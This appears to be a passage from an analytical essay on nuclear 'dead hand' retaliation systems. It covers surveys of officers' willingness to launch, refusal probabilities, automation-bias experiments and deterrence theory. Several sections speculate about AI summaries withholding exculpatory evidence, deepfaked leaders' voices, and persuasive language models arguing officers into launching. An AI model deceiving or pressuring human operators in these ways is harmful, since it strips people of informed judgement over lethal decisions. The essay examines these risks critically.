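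In another survey that month, the same lab found less obedience among 750 veterans and active-duty personnel. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority*, 44 percent said they would take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, 42 percent said they would refuse, and 14 percent chose "other". Some of this last group said their decision would depend on whether an enemy had used nuclear weapons against the United States first.

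These figures probably overstate refusal among missile crews in a retaliation. The Air Force has screened and drilled its crews, while the respondents were a much broader group. The question also described a civilian city, but a crew would receive the number of a war plan. Even so, a few minutes of thinking about the law was enough to produce the gap between 69 and 56 percent, and launch crews would not have that time.

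### The duty to disobey

American military law requires troops to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order in wartime can carry the death penalty, and an officer who misjudges whether an order is lawful takes a serious risk by either obeying or refusing it.

Lawyers disagree about whether officers could lawfully refuse an order to launch nuclear weapons. Colangelo (2018), in *Duty to Disobey*, argues that officers must refuse illegal nuclear strike orders and may face criminal and civil liability if they don't. An article in Lawfare argues instead that domestic law doesn't limit the president's use of this type of force and international law regulates it very little. On this view, the president's order would be lawful, and an officer who refused it might face a court-martial. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*, warns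 that without a clear definition of unlawful orders, troops risk obeying them.

A clearer definition would help the crews little because they lack the facts to apply it. Military lawyers review the war plans in advance, and subordinates presume that an order arriving through the proper chain is legal. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that a very destructive strike could pass that review. A strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans would be proportionate, he said, if planners could show that it would really save them.

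That argument is harder to make once the attack has landed and many of those Americans are dead, which is the situation a dead hand is built for. Retaliation might still prevent further strikes. If it wouldn't, its defenders would have to rely on the law of reprisal, which Blair considers a dubious justification for killing millions of civilians. Some people would refuse on moral grounds even if the law allowed retaliation. The Israeli military ethicist Moshe Halbertal told Ron Rosenbaum, who wrote the Slate article, that no nuclear retaliation is morally acceptable. An officer who agreed with him would have no reason to carry out the threat once it had failed to prevent the attack.

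### Two crews out of five

The two-vote rule can be used to estimate how many refusals would stop a squadron from launching. Suppose that each of the five crews refuses with probability *q*, independently of the others. The order fails if all five refuse or if exactly four do, so the chance that it succeeds is 1 − *q*⁵ − 5(1 − *q*)*q*⁴.

If each crew is as likely to refuse as to obey, there are 32 equally likely combinations of decisions. In one of them no crew votes to launch, and in five only one does. In the other 26, at least two crews vote to launch, so the missiles are launched 81 percent of the time. An airborne command post can also supply one of the two required votes, and then one willing crew is enough.

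| Chance that each crew refuses | Success if crews decide independently | Success if an aircraft supplies one vote | Success if all crews decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | Over 99% | 80% |
| 50% | 81% | 97% | 50% |
| 80% | 26% | 67% | 20% |

The survey figures can go into the same formula, though they don't come from missile crews. If 69 percent of officers would obey and each crew needs both of its officers, a crew votes to launch about 48 percent of the time and the order succeeds in 78 percent of cases. At 56 percent obedience, the order succeeds in only half of cases. A 13-point drop in individual obedience lowers the squadron's chance of carrying out the order by 28 points because the two-person rule magnifies the effect of each officer's doubts.

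Real crews would not decide independently, though. All five would have had the same training, seen the same news and received the same message at the same moment, and anything suspicious about the order would be visible to all of them. Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and all the others recognised that the order was a mistake. It was not a launch order, but it shows that shared doubt can lead nearly every crew to disregard an order.

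Refusal can also spread. The Conversation cites the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases and found that when some troops disobey, others find the courage to disobey more easily. But an officer who expects the other crews to fire may decide that refusing would save hardly anyone. The table's last column shows the extreme case, in which all five crews make the same choice. The extra crews then make no difference, because the order succeeds exactly as often as one crew would obey it. An aircraft that can launch the missiles without any of the crews avoids this problem, as long as the people on board don't share the crews' doubts.

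It is harder to judge whether Russian officers would obey a nuclear order from Vladimir Putin, because there is no comparable survey of them. Putin appoints both the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, which is a reason to expect obedience. But he may need both men's agreement, and Soviet commanders did ignore an order they thought was wrong. They took that order for a malfunction, however, and ignoring a suspected malfunction is easier than defying a president who plainly means it. If the General Staff can still launch missiles remotely, Putin would need only a few officers at the command posts to obey, and the missile crews' willingness would matter little.

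## How could a dead hand press human subordinates to launch?

No published design describes a dead hand built to force its operators to launch. The nearest arguments concern systems that wouldn't need operators. In *When Decapitation No Longer Matters*, Wu (2026) imagines a state that authorises retaliation in advance and insulates it from "real-time human intervention". Killing the leaders wouldn't prevent retaliation, because nobody would have to approve the launch at the time. Wu argues that politicians make the decision when they set the system's rules, so the machine doesn't decide anything. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) renewed their 2019 proposal for a system that would act on responses the president had already chosen. Like Wu, they are concerned with the loss of leaders rather than with operators refusing to launch.

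No known system combines all the elements of a dead hand that could press its officers to launch, so this section draws them from separate practices and proposals. Some exist in nuclear forces, some exist only in conventional weapons, and some are speculation.

Persuasion gives an officer reasons to launch, while deception gives him a false belief that leads him to launch. Coercion threatens him with harm if he doesn't launch, and replacement means the system acts in his place. Compelling someone ordinarily means leaving him no acceptable alternative, so saying that a system compels an officer to launch is a much stronger claim than saying that it makes him more likely to.

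### Isolated officers with fixed criteria

Perimeter's bunker is the clearest example of this pressure in a system that a state has built. Its duty officers receive the power to launch only after their superiors have fallen silent, so they have nobody to ask. The checklist also reduces their decision to whether three conditions hold, whereas a president would have to ask whether retaliation still served any purpose.

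How much pressure this puts on the officers depends on the wording of their orders. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers "were to launch" the command rockets, but Yarynich insisted that they "can" launch. An officer who agrees that the conditions hold has no decision left to make if his orders require him to launch, but if they only permit it, he has the same decision that the dead president or general secretary would have had.

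In 2022 North Korea declared that if an attack endangered its nuclear command, a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately". The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, reads this as a possible sign of interest in full automation. But it could equally be a standing order to human officers, who would then not be allowed to wait.

Two episodes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 show what isolated officers may do without any machine pressing them. Yarynich recalled in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) that a man named Victor told him Soviet missile officers in Cuba had decided to launch if American aircraft attacked their positions. They had 40 missiles, each with a one-megaton warhead and enough range to reach Washington. "Technically, we could do it," Victor said. In the same week, a Soviet submarine that had been out of contact with Moscow for days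 came under depth-charge attack. Popular Science's *A few small goofs nearly threw the world into nuclear war* recounts that the submarine's exhausted captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Three officers had to agree to fire it, and by most accounts one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

Isolation made both groups more willing to use nuclear weapons. It did not determine the outcome on the submarine because the captain still needed the agreement of people who could argue with him. A dead hand that gave the decision to a single officer would remove that requirement.

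AI could add to the pressure by judging whether the system's criteria have been met. An officer couldn't easily check a program's conclusion, drawn from thousands of signals, that the national leadership has ceased to function, whereas he can understand what it means when sensors register an explosion and a telephone line goes dead. Governments might also isolate more officers out of fear of AI. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that if advanced AI made it easy to assassinate a president with drones, the United States could give launch authority to more people, and other countries might adopt dead hands. This is a forecast about technology that doesn't yet exist, and no government has announced such a plan.

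### Launch unless somebody objects

Ordinary launch procedures require people to act, but a dead hand could make launch the default, so that it goes ahead unless somebody stops it in time. The original Soviet plan for Perimeter worked this way, though only the leaders could have stopped the launch. There is no public evidence that any state has built a nuclear system in which subordinates' only power is to stop a launch.

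Operators in conventional air defence have faced similar pressure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

Making launch the default raises the chance of a launch even if it changes nobody's mind. Suppose that when time runs out, there is a 40 percent chance that an officer has decided to launch, a 30 percent chance that he has decided to refuse, and a 30 percent chance that he is undecided. If launching requires him to act, the chance of a launch is 40 percent. If the launch happens unless he objects, it is 70 percent, because his indecision counts as consent. If three such officers decide independently, the chance that all three act is about 6 percent, while the chance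 that none of them objects is about 34 percent. A shorter deadline would widen the gap by leaving more officers undecided.

Defaults also shift responsibility. An officer who objects, possibly on a hunch, has to answer for his country's failure to retaliate, while one who lets the countdown run out has not ordered anything.

A war plan can make launching the default even without a timer. Blair (2014) cites General Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, on why a president would need far more will to withhold an attack than to authorise one. Winnefeld (Carnegie Endowment, 2019) attributes this pressure to the belief that a president can only launch at once or do nothing. If officers share that belief, they see refusing to launch as surrender, even when their country could still retaliate after waiting an hour.

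AI would add little to a system that launches by default unless an officer stops it, since the default requires only a timer. It could, however, make governments more willing to use such a system if they came to trust the assessment that starts the timer. The officer could still stop the launch, but he would need a reason to do so before time ran out.

### A single source of information

An officer who wants to object needs evidence, and a system that controls what he sees can leave him without any. Perimeter's design came close to this, because the crew deep underground would have known little about the world above except what the sensors and the failed links indicated.

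Petrov could judge the 1983 alarm false partly because he saw its details. If his screen had shown only "attack, high confidence", he would not have known how few missiles the system had reported or that the satellites' images did not confirm them. American officers could also check the details of an alarm in November 1979, when data from a test scenario entered their warning system and looked like a Soviet attack. Radars that did not depend on the faulty data helped them find the mistake.

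AI could remove such details by summarising them. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, warns that neural networks, a form of machine learning, can reach a wrong decision that operators lack the time or information to challenge. An officer who asks such a program why it classified something as an attack may get no useful answer. Messmer points to Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, which reportedly made many errors while its operators had too little time to verify its recommendations.

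Nobody has proposed making AI a launch crew's only source of information. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that AI could improve how the warning system processes, verifies and presents information as the United States modernises its nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Better presentation could help an officer spot an error, and several independent programs would be harder to fool than one.

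Dependence on a single summary can also develop without anybody planning it. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. An officer with fifty feeds and five minutes will probably read only the summary.

An accurate summary on the officer's screen persuades him, but it would deceive him if the designers had set the system to leave out evidence that no attack was under way. Such a design is hypothetical, though the officer could not tell which kind of summary he was reading. He could still disbelieve it, but he would have no evidence to show his colleagues.

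### Orders that do not reveal their sender

Crews further down the chain see only the launch order, not the warning data, and part of Perimeter could produce a valid order without a leader. According to Blair, its equipment "forms an order to launch, complete with unlock codes". A submarine or bomber crew that received this order could not tell whether the General Staff had just sent it or a machine had assembled it after the General Staff was gone, because the codes prove only that the sender has them.

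American crews have also acted without knowing who was giving the orders. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, recalls waiting in his underground capsule in 1973, after American nuclear forces had gone to their highest alert since the Cuban missile crisis. Hundreds of hours in simulators had led his crew to see a launch order as inevitable. They did not know that President Nixon had gone to bed "under the influence" and that other officials had raised the alert while he slept. If a launch order had followed, the crew would have been no better able to tell who was behind it.

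A dead hand could in principle use AI to address officers with the face and voice of a president who was already dead. The Modern War Institute warns that an enemy might use advanced AI to produce convincing fakes of key people in a country's nuclear chain of command, and a government could deceive its own officers in the same way. Nobody has published a proposal to do so. The deception would be pointless with missile crews, who check codes and don't expect a conversation, but it might matter with senior officers like Kehler, who said he would ask the president what was happening and why.

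The deception would work only as long as the officers did not suspect it. Once they knew that their own command might send them fake messages from their leaders, they would have reason to doubt a real president's order to retaliate. An enemy could exploit that doubt by claiming that a genuine order was fake. A government that publicised its dead hand to deter attack would also be telling its own crews that a machine might have written their orders. They might still obey if the government had ordered them in advance to treat such messages as lawful, in which case it would not need to hide who had sent them.

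### Passing over anyone who refuses

Some nuclear forces can already launch missiles even if some crews refuse. The two-vote rule for American missiles lets willing crews override unwilling ones, and Russia may be able to launch remotely. According to Blair, Perimeter would launch even truck-mounted missiles without local crews. Automation also reduces how many people a government needs to cooperate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), report that automation cut the time Russia would need to retarget and launch all its missiles to ten seconds once its leaders had decided to launch.

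In another scenario, which is only imagined, a dead hand could offer the decision to one officer after another until somebody accepted. If each officer had an 80 percent chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance that ten officers would all refuse would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the system would find a willing officer about 89 percent of the time. AI could shorten the search by predicting from personnel records who would agree. Real officers would share some doubts, however, so an order that looked false to the first would probably look false to many of the others.

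No single officer in this arrangement can prevent the launch by refusing. That may make refusal seem pointless, especially if it carries a penalty, but it could also make refusal easier. An officer who believes in retaliation but does not want to kill millions of people himself can decline and leave it to the next person. If enough officers reasoned this way, nobody would launch.

Submarines are much harder to run without their crews, so Britain, with all its weapons at sea, has to rely on their willingness.

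### Monitoring and punishment

States already screen their launch officers and remove those who seem unreliable. Harold Hering lost his place in missile training, and he told Radiolab that the Air Force also withheld his promotion, took him off flight status, revoked his security clearance and permanently disqualified him from work with nuclear weapons. The general in charge of Strategic Air Command wrote that whenever Hering said he would turn his keys, he added a condition, such as that the order be legal or the launch necessary. Hering called this false, but either way, the general's complaint shows that the Air Force wanted officers to agree to launch without conditions.

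Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, gave the reason on the same programme: deterrence fails if the other side doubts that the United States would respond. Blair told Radiolab that his own training had conditioned the crews "almost like a Pavlovian dog".

There is no public evidence that any nuclear state uses AI to watch its crews for signs of disobedience. A state could probably do so with existing technology, for example by comparing how quickly officers respond in drills or flagging doubts in what they say and write. This would make crews more obedient mainly by removing officers who might refuse, without anyone having to threaten the rest during a war. The Air Force identified Hering only after he asked a question, whereas an AI monitor might have identified him earlier.

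Threats are much weaker once a war has started. American launch officers carried sidearms when Hering served, and a Radiolab host asked him what he would do if his partner pointed a gun at him and told him to turn his key. Hering said, "I wouldn't do it," and that he would draw his own weapon. Shooting him would not have helped his partner, because the keys had to turn at the same time.

Legal punishment has a different weakness, because only a surviving state can carry it out. If a real attack has destroyed the government, the officer may doubt that he will ever be court-martialed, and his family may already be dead. After a false alarm, the government is intact and can punish him for refusing. The threat is therefore strongest when launching would be a mistake. A harsher penalty wouldn't fix this, since it would also fall mostly on officers who refuse false orders.

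An officer who refused to launch on a false alarm could be punished even though he had kept his government from starting a nuclear war by accident. Messmer writes that Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to follow protocol. If the attack was real but limited, it could kill the leaders and leave the military courts working, so punishment would still be a serious possibility.

### Does any of this compel an officer?

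| Form of pressure | How far it has gone | Main way it works | What the officer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation with fixed criteria | Built, in Perimeter | Persuasion | Dispute the conditions, and perhaps decline |
| Launch by default | Built in air defence; Soviet leaders rejected a nuclear version | Partial replacement | Stop the launch in time |
| Single source of information | Partly built | Persuasion, or deception if it hides evidence | Disbelieve it |
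| Orders that hide their sender | Built | Deception, if crews assume a leader sent them | Query the order or refuse |
| Passing over refusers | Built for some missiles | Replacement | Refuse without stopping the launch |
| Monitoring and punishment | Built for peacetime, without AI | Coercion | Refuse and accept the penalty |

The word "compel" fits only coercion well, and coercion is the method a destroyed state is least able to carry out. An officer persuaded by evidence still makes a decision, even if he makes it quickly. A deceived officer also turns his key willingly, although the designers have controlled the outcome more completely than any threat could. Replacement compels nobody, because the officer it bypasses does nothing. Defaults are harder to classify, because the machine acts but the officer could have stopped it.

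Several weaker pressures might still combine to feel like compulsion. An officer could be alone with a single display and a short deadline, knowing that somebody else will launch if he doesn't. Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly that his years as a launch officer had shown him "there's really no latitude to question an order". He was describing the 1970s, when the pressure came from training, speed and rank. He could still physically refuse, but he had neither the time nor the information to judge whether he should.

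Advanced AI could make the greatest difference through persuasion. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, considers the opposite danger, in which an attacker uses AI to talk leaders out of retaliating. The essay tentatively predicts that such persuasion would work very well on an ordinary person but much less well on leaders with their own trusted AI advisers. A bunker crew would have no independent adviser, so a persuasive program in the bunker would meet little resistance. The crew would also be vulnerable to an enemy's program if one could reach them, which gives a designer a reason to isolate them further. All this assumes that AI will be very persuasive, which the essay only predicts.

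### Why keep an officer at all?

For a government that distrusts its crews, letting the machine launch would be simpler than pressing them to do it. Soviet planners considered this, but the leadership did not adopt it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the decision to AI in future either, partly because enemies could manipulate the system and partly because it would have so little training data.

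Both of these are reasons to want a person who can catch errors, but pressure to launch makes him less likely to stop a false alarm as well as less likely to refuse a genuine order. Suppose an officer under no pressure would stop 90 percent of false alarms and wrongly refuse 30 percent of genuine orders. Pressure that halved his refusals in both cases would cut failed retaliations from 30 to 15 percent, but it would also raise the share of false alarms that end in a launch from 10 to 55 percent. These figures are invented, but any pressure that is the same in real attacks and false alarms would reduce failed retaliations and increase mistaken launches. A government that wants the officer as a safeguard would do better to give him more time and more independent information, even if he then refuses more often.

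Legitimacy is another reason to keep a human in the system. A deterrent may be more acceptable to people if a person makes the final decision, and leaders may want that person to be someone other than themselves. Yarynich thought that Perimeter relieved politicians of sole responsibility. An officer in a bunker lets them give up the decision without admitting that they have given it to a machine, but only if he has a real choice or at least appears to have one.

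Governments could also keep an officer in the launch process just to satisfy a rule. The Modern War Institute cites Herbert Lin's complaint that official promises to keep a human in the loop are poorly defined and often don't make clear whether they cover the assessment of warning data. A state could keep such a promise on paper by having an officer confirm whatever the machine reports. His superiors would then have reason to press him, because they would want him to turn the key without using his own judgement. They would hardly need threats if they chose an officer who had never asked a question like Hering's, showed him one screen, and gave him very little time.

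## How far do machine advice and time pressure sway human judgement?

An officer with one screen and a few minutes to act would have to decide how far to trust what it shows. Psychologists have studied decisions like this since the 1990s. They cannot test launch crews in a real nuclear attack, so they have tested students, cadets and members of the public on tasks ranging from identifying aircraft to playing the president in virtual reality.

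### Missed events and wrong advice

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a monitoring task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better, a result Horowitz (2026) quotes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Those with the aid made errors of omission, missing events it had not pointed out, and errors of commission, following its wrong recommendations when their training and other, fully accurate indicators contradicted them.

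A dead hand could lead its crew into errors of both commission and omission. An officer who accepted a false report of an attack would be making an error of commission. He would be making an error of omission if he overlooked signs that the national leaders were still alive because the system had not displayed those signs.

A more reliable machine doesn't necessarily reduce human error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people make more automation errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A dead hand might go decades without a false alarm, so its crew would never have seen it fail.

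A program's reliability can also mislead its operators because attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in 100,000, and a program never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. It is right on 99.999 percent of days, yet about half of its alarms are false. An alarm is more believable during a crisis, when an attack is more likely, but a crew that knew only that the program was almost never wrong could still easily trust an alarm too much.

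### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on AI advice in a military task. It involved 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look.

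After a participant answered, a supposed team member usually recommended an answer, and the participant could then change their own. The researchers described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the recommendation was right. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice.

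People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. People with the lowest score had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a middling score and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn explain that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more learn its limits.

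Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Much of this deference was reasonable, because the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice.

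The experiment provides less evidence about time pressure. People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds differed both in how long people had to look and in how much of the aircraft was hidden, so it is unclear how much of this fairly small effect was due to time.

### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy and compared the results with those of the 702 people in the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were less likely to over-rely on the AI. They switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9 percent for the civilians.

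Those rounds include many in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets had about an 8 percent chance of switching to its answer and civilians about 18 percent, according to the researchers' statistical model. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 percent during practice against the civilians' 52 percent, but the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

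The results can't prove that military training caused the difference. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets had studied more science and engineering and knew more about AI. The test also didn't measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that distrust of the machine was much more common than over-reliance. That figure probably overstates this distrust. The 702 civilians each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 percent of them, which should give roughly 1,580 rounds with AI advice. The researchers count 1,592, so they seem to have included people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change. They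 acknowledge that someone who keeps a first answer may simply be confident in it.

The cadets responded to advice in much the same way whether it came from an AI or a human. They changed their answers after 8.5 percent of recommendations when the source was described as extensively tested, and after 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as good judgement, and in most settings it would be. But a missile crew would have to take its government's word for the testing, and nobody can test a dead hand against a real nuclear attack.

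An officer may also follow a machine without any bias of his own, because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, standing orders could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. They also doubt the early reports that operators of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think its use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training the operators to be more sceptical would have changed little, because commanders had decided how much error to accept.

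### Too much trust, then too little

People under stress also sometimes reject correct machine advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Horowitz places both mistakes in a three-stage sequence. When a technology is new, people expect more of it than it can do, so they over-rely on it and stop looking for errors. Accidents and disappointments then create a "trust gap", in which people trust the technology too little even as it improves. With enough experience, their expectations come to match its performance, a stage he calls calibration.

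His example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. He also cites a survey from almost a decade ago, in which soldiers calling for air support preferred a plane with a pilot aboard to a drone with identical capabilities.

Horowitz expects the first stage to be the most dangerous for nuclear weapons, because militaries might trust an algorithm with early warning before it is reliable enough. A trust gap can also do harm if it leads officers to ignore a tool that could expose a false alarm. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to help the U.S. Space Force remove false missile tracks, and suggests that AI could also recognise when a faulty sensor had caused a warning. A crew that distrusted such a tool might believe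 the faulty sensor instead. Horowitz adds that a small trust gap could still be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias.

The sequence is a model, and Horowitz says there is too little evidence to test it on AI in nuclear forces. Some technologies skip the early hype, and a bad accident can set adoption back. He expects education to help people reach calibration sooner, and cites studies of training in which operators experience an automated aid's failures.

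The bunker crew of a dead-hand system may never learn how far to trust it. People learn this by seeing a machine succeed and fail, as the participants did in their practice rounds. Officers who watch for missile launches get some of this experience from test flights and false alarms. A bunker crew would get almost none, because its system is meant to act once, after events that have never happened. Simulations would help only as far as they resembled a real attack.

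### Eight minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, used virtual reality to simulate a president's decision during a nuclear attack. Princeton SGS's *The Nuclear Biscuit* outlines the project. Between September and December 2021, they tested Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Each participant played the president, learned of an incoming nuclear attack, and had a few minutes to choose a response before the attack destroyed the country's land-based missiles.

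Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a summary of a podcast interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of participants launched, even when they had heard that the alarm might be false. While the experiment was still under way, Kütt said that most people picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond", according to ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a repost of a Guardian report. Both accounts have a majority launching, but a third of participants is more than "very few", so they may cover different groups or count different things.

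Weiner told the Guardian that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. In a later interview, she said that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and protect military assets rather than human lives. Weiner (2024) concluded in *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, a talk at Stanford, that the results call into question the assumption that a president would weigh the choices rationally.

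To measure how much time pressure contributed to the majority's decision to launch, researchers would need to compare them with people who received the same warning but had hours to think. Some participants may have launched because they believe in retaliation, and they might have done so however much time they had.

The way advisers present the choices also affects decisions, as Weiner found in a separate survey experiment. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) reports that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was listed as an option than when they saw only a list of strikes. Many of those who declined would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. They could have refused in either version, but apparently would not have thought of it unless it was listed. Weiner wants any briefing to present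 not launching as prominently as the other options.

This finding applies more directly to a bunker than most of the others do, because someone has to design the officer's screen. If the screen listed three war plans and no option to decline, officers could still refuse, but fewer probably would.

### A million deaths as a number

Slovic and Lin argue that people would be prone to misjudge a nuclear decision even if AI gave them perfectly accurate information. One reason is "psychic numbing", in which feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Another is that an immediate goal, such as stopping an attack, can draw attention away from consequences that are larger but harder to picture, such as famine after a nuclear war.

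The main evidence in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) is a survey experiment with 2,957 American adults, most of whom took part in September 2024. Participants read about a ground war against Iran that the United States would win, but only after another 100 to 40,000 American troops died, depending on the version. They could let the war continue or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Half read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half that it would kill 2 million.

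Slovic and Lin report that 31.6 percent chose the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 people. Support was only four points lower, at 27.6 percent, for the larger strike, which would kill twenty times as many. The researchers then showed everyone both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate by comparison.

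The survey did not involve AI, so the link to machines is Slovic and Lin's argument, not a finding. They give the example of a military exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official reads too much into it because the information arrives faster than he can put it in context. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) describes a related bias, the "illusion of validity", which is undue confidence in a judgement because the evidence seems to fit together, as light, shaking and a dead telephone line would.

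### What would carry over to a bunker

The cadets are the closest match to a bunker crew. Their average age was just under 23, and Thompson, describing Perimeter, imagines a 25-year-old on duty. But the cadets had learned to question an AI's advice, while launch crews drill until following a valid order becomes routine. An officer could have both kinds of training, and no experiment shows which would guide the officer's decision when they conflict.

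The aircraft experiments may understate how much a bunker officer would rely on the machine. Participants saw the aircraft and gave an answer before they got any advice, so the researchers measured how often advice changed a judgement already made. An officer in a bunker would usually have no earlier judgement of his own, so he would start from the machine's assessment and need a reason, like Petrov's in 1983, to depart from it.

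Horowitz and Kahn, however, cite research showing that people become more cautious about algorithms as a decision becomes more serious. A wrong answer about an aircraft on a screen had no consequences for the participants, but an officer who knew that he might be about to kill millions of people by mistake could look much harder for a flaw in the evidence.

The effect of believing that one's country has been destroyed is the hardest to predict, because no ethical experiment could create that belief. The Iran survey suggests two opposing effects. People who favoured harsh punishment at home, such as the death penalty, were more likely to support a nuclear strike, and grief and anger might produce a similar wish to punish in officers who had never felt it. But many participants wanted to protect American troops, and support was lower when the scenario did not mention any troops to save. Retaliation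 after a devastating attack might save nobody, so an officer who wanted above all to protect his own people would have less reason to launch.

A dead-hand crew would also face different time pressure from the president in the virtual-reality experiment, because a dead hand is used after the missiles have landed. The crew might still have to hurry if a second wave of missiles were coming or their communications were failing. Otherwise the designers would set the deadline, and by Thompson's account Perimeter itself could wait up to an hour for further signs of attack. Horowitz notes that faster detection could give people more time to think, provided that their superiors didn't respond by shortening the deadline.

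In the aircraft experiments the AI made only one recommendation. A language model could keep talking, answer each of the officer's doubts and adjust its argument to what he seemed to care about. The results don't show whether this would persuade more people than a single recommendation or make them more wary. But the cadets gave more weight to a source simply because the researchers had described it as well tested, and a language model could make that claim about itself.

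## Does automatic retaliation deter an attack better than human retaliation?

An attacker has less to fear if it expects retaliation to fail because the leaders will be dead or the crews unwilling to launch. Supporters of automatic retaliation want to remove doubts about whether a country would strike back. Strategists were already arguing about the idea in the early years of the long-range missile.

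### A threat that nobody can call off

In 1960, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation. In a passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined a $10 billion device, buried thousands of feet underground, that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors would set it off if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, the device seemed the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would automatically kill himself and the Soviet population.

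Kahn still rejected the doomsday machine. According to the Hudson Institute, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable. The machine was not controllable enough. If it failed to deter an attack, it would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. Kahn had worried that some colonel would draw up a formal requirement for one, but almost everyone he discussed it with found it unacceptable.

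A dead hand is closer to what Kahn called a Homicide Pact Machine, in which any attack automatically leads each side to destroy the other. He thought it had many of the drawbacks of a Doomsday Machine in a milder form. Its main advantage was that people would be killed by the enemy's weapons instead of their own, which he expected to matter more to policymakers than to intellectuals. He considered the idea dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

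Economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains how giving up control can make a threat more believable. In his example, a buyer is willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

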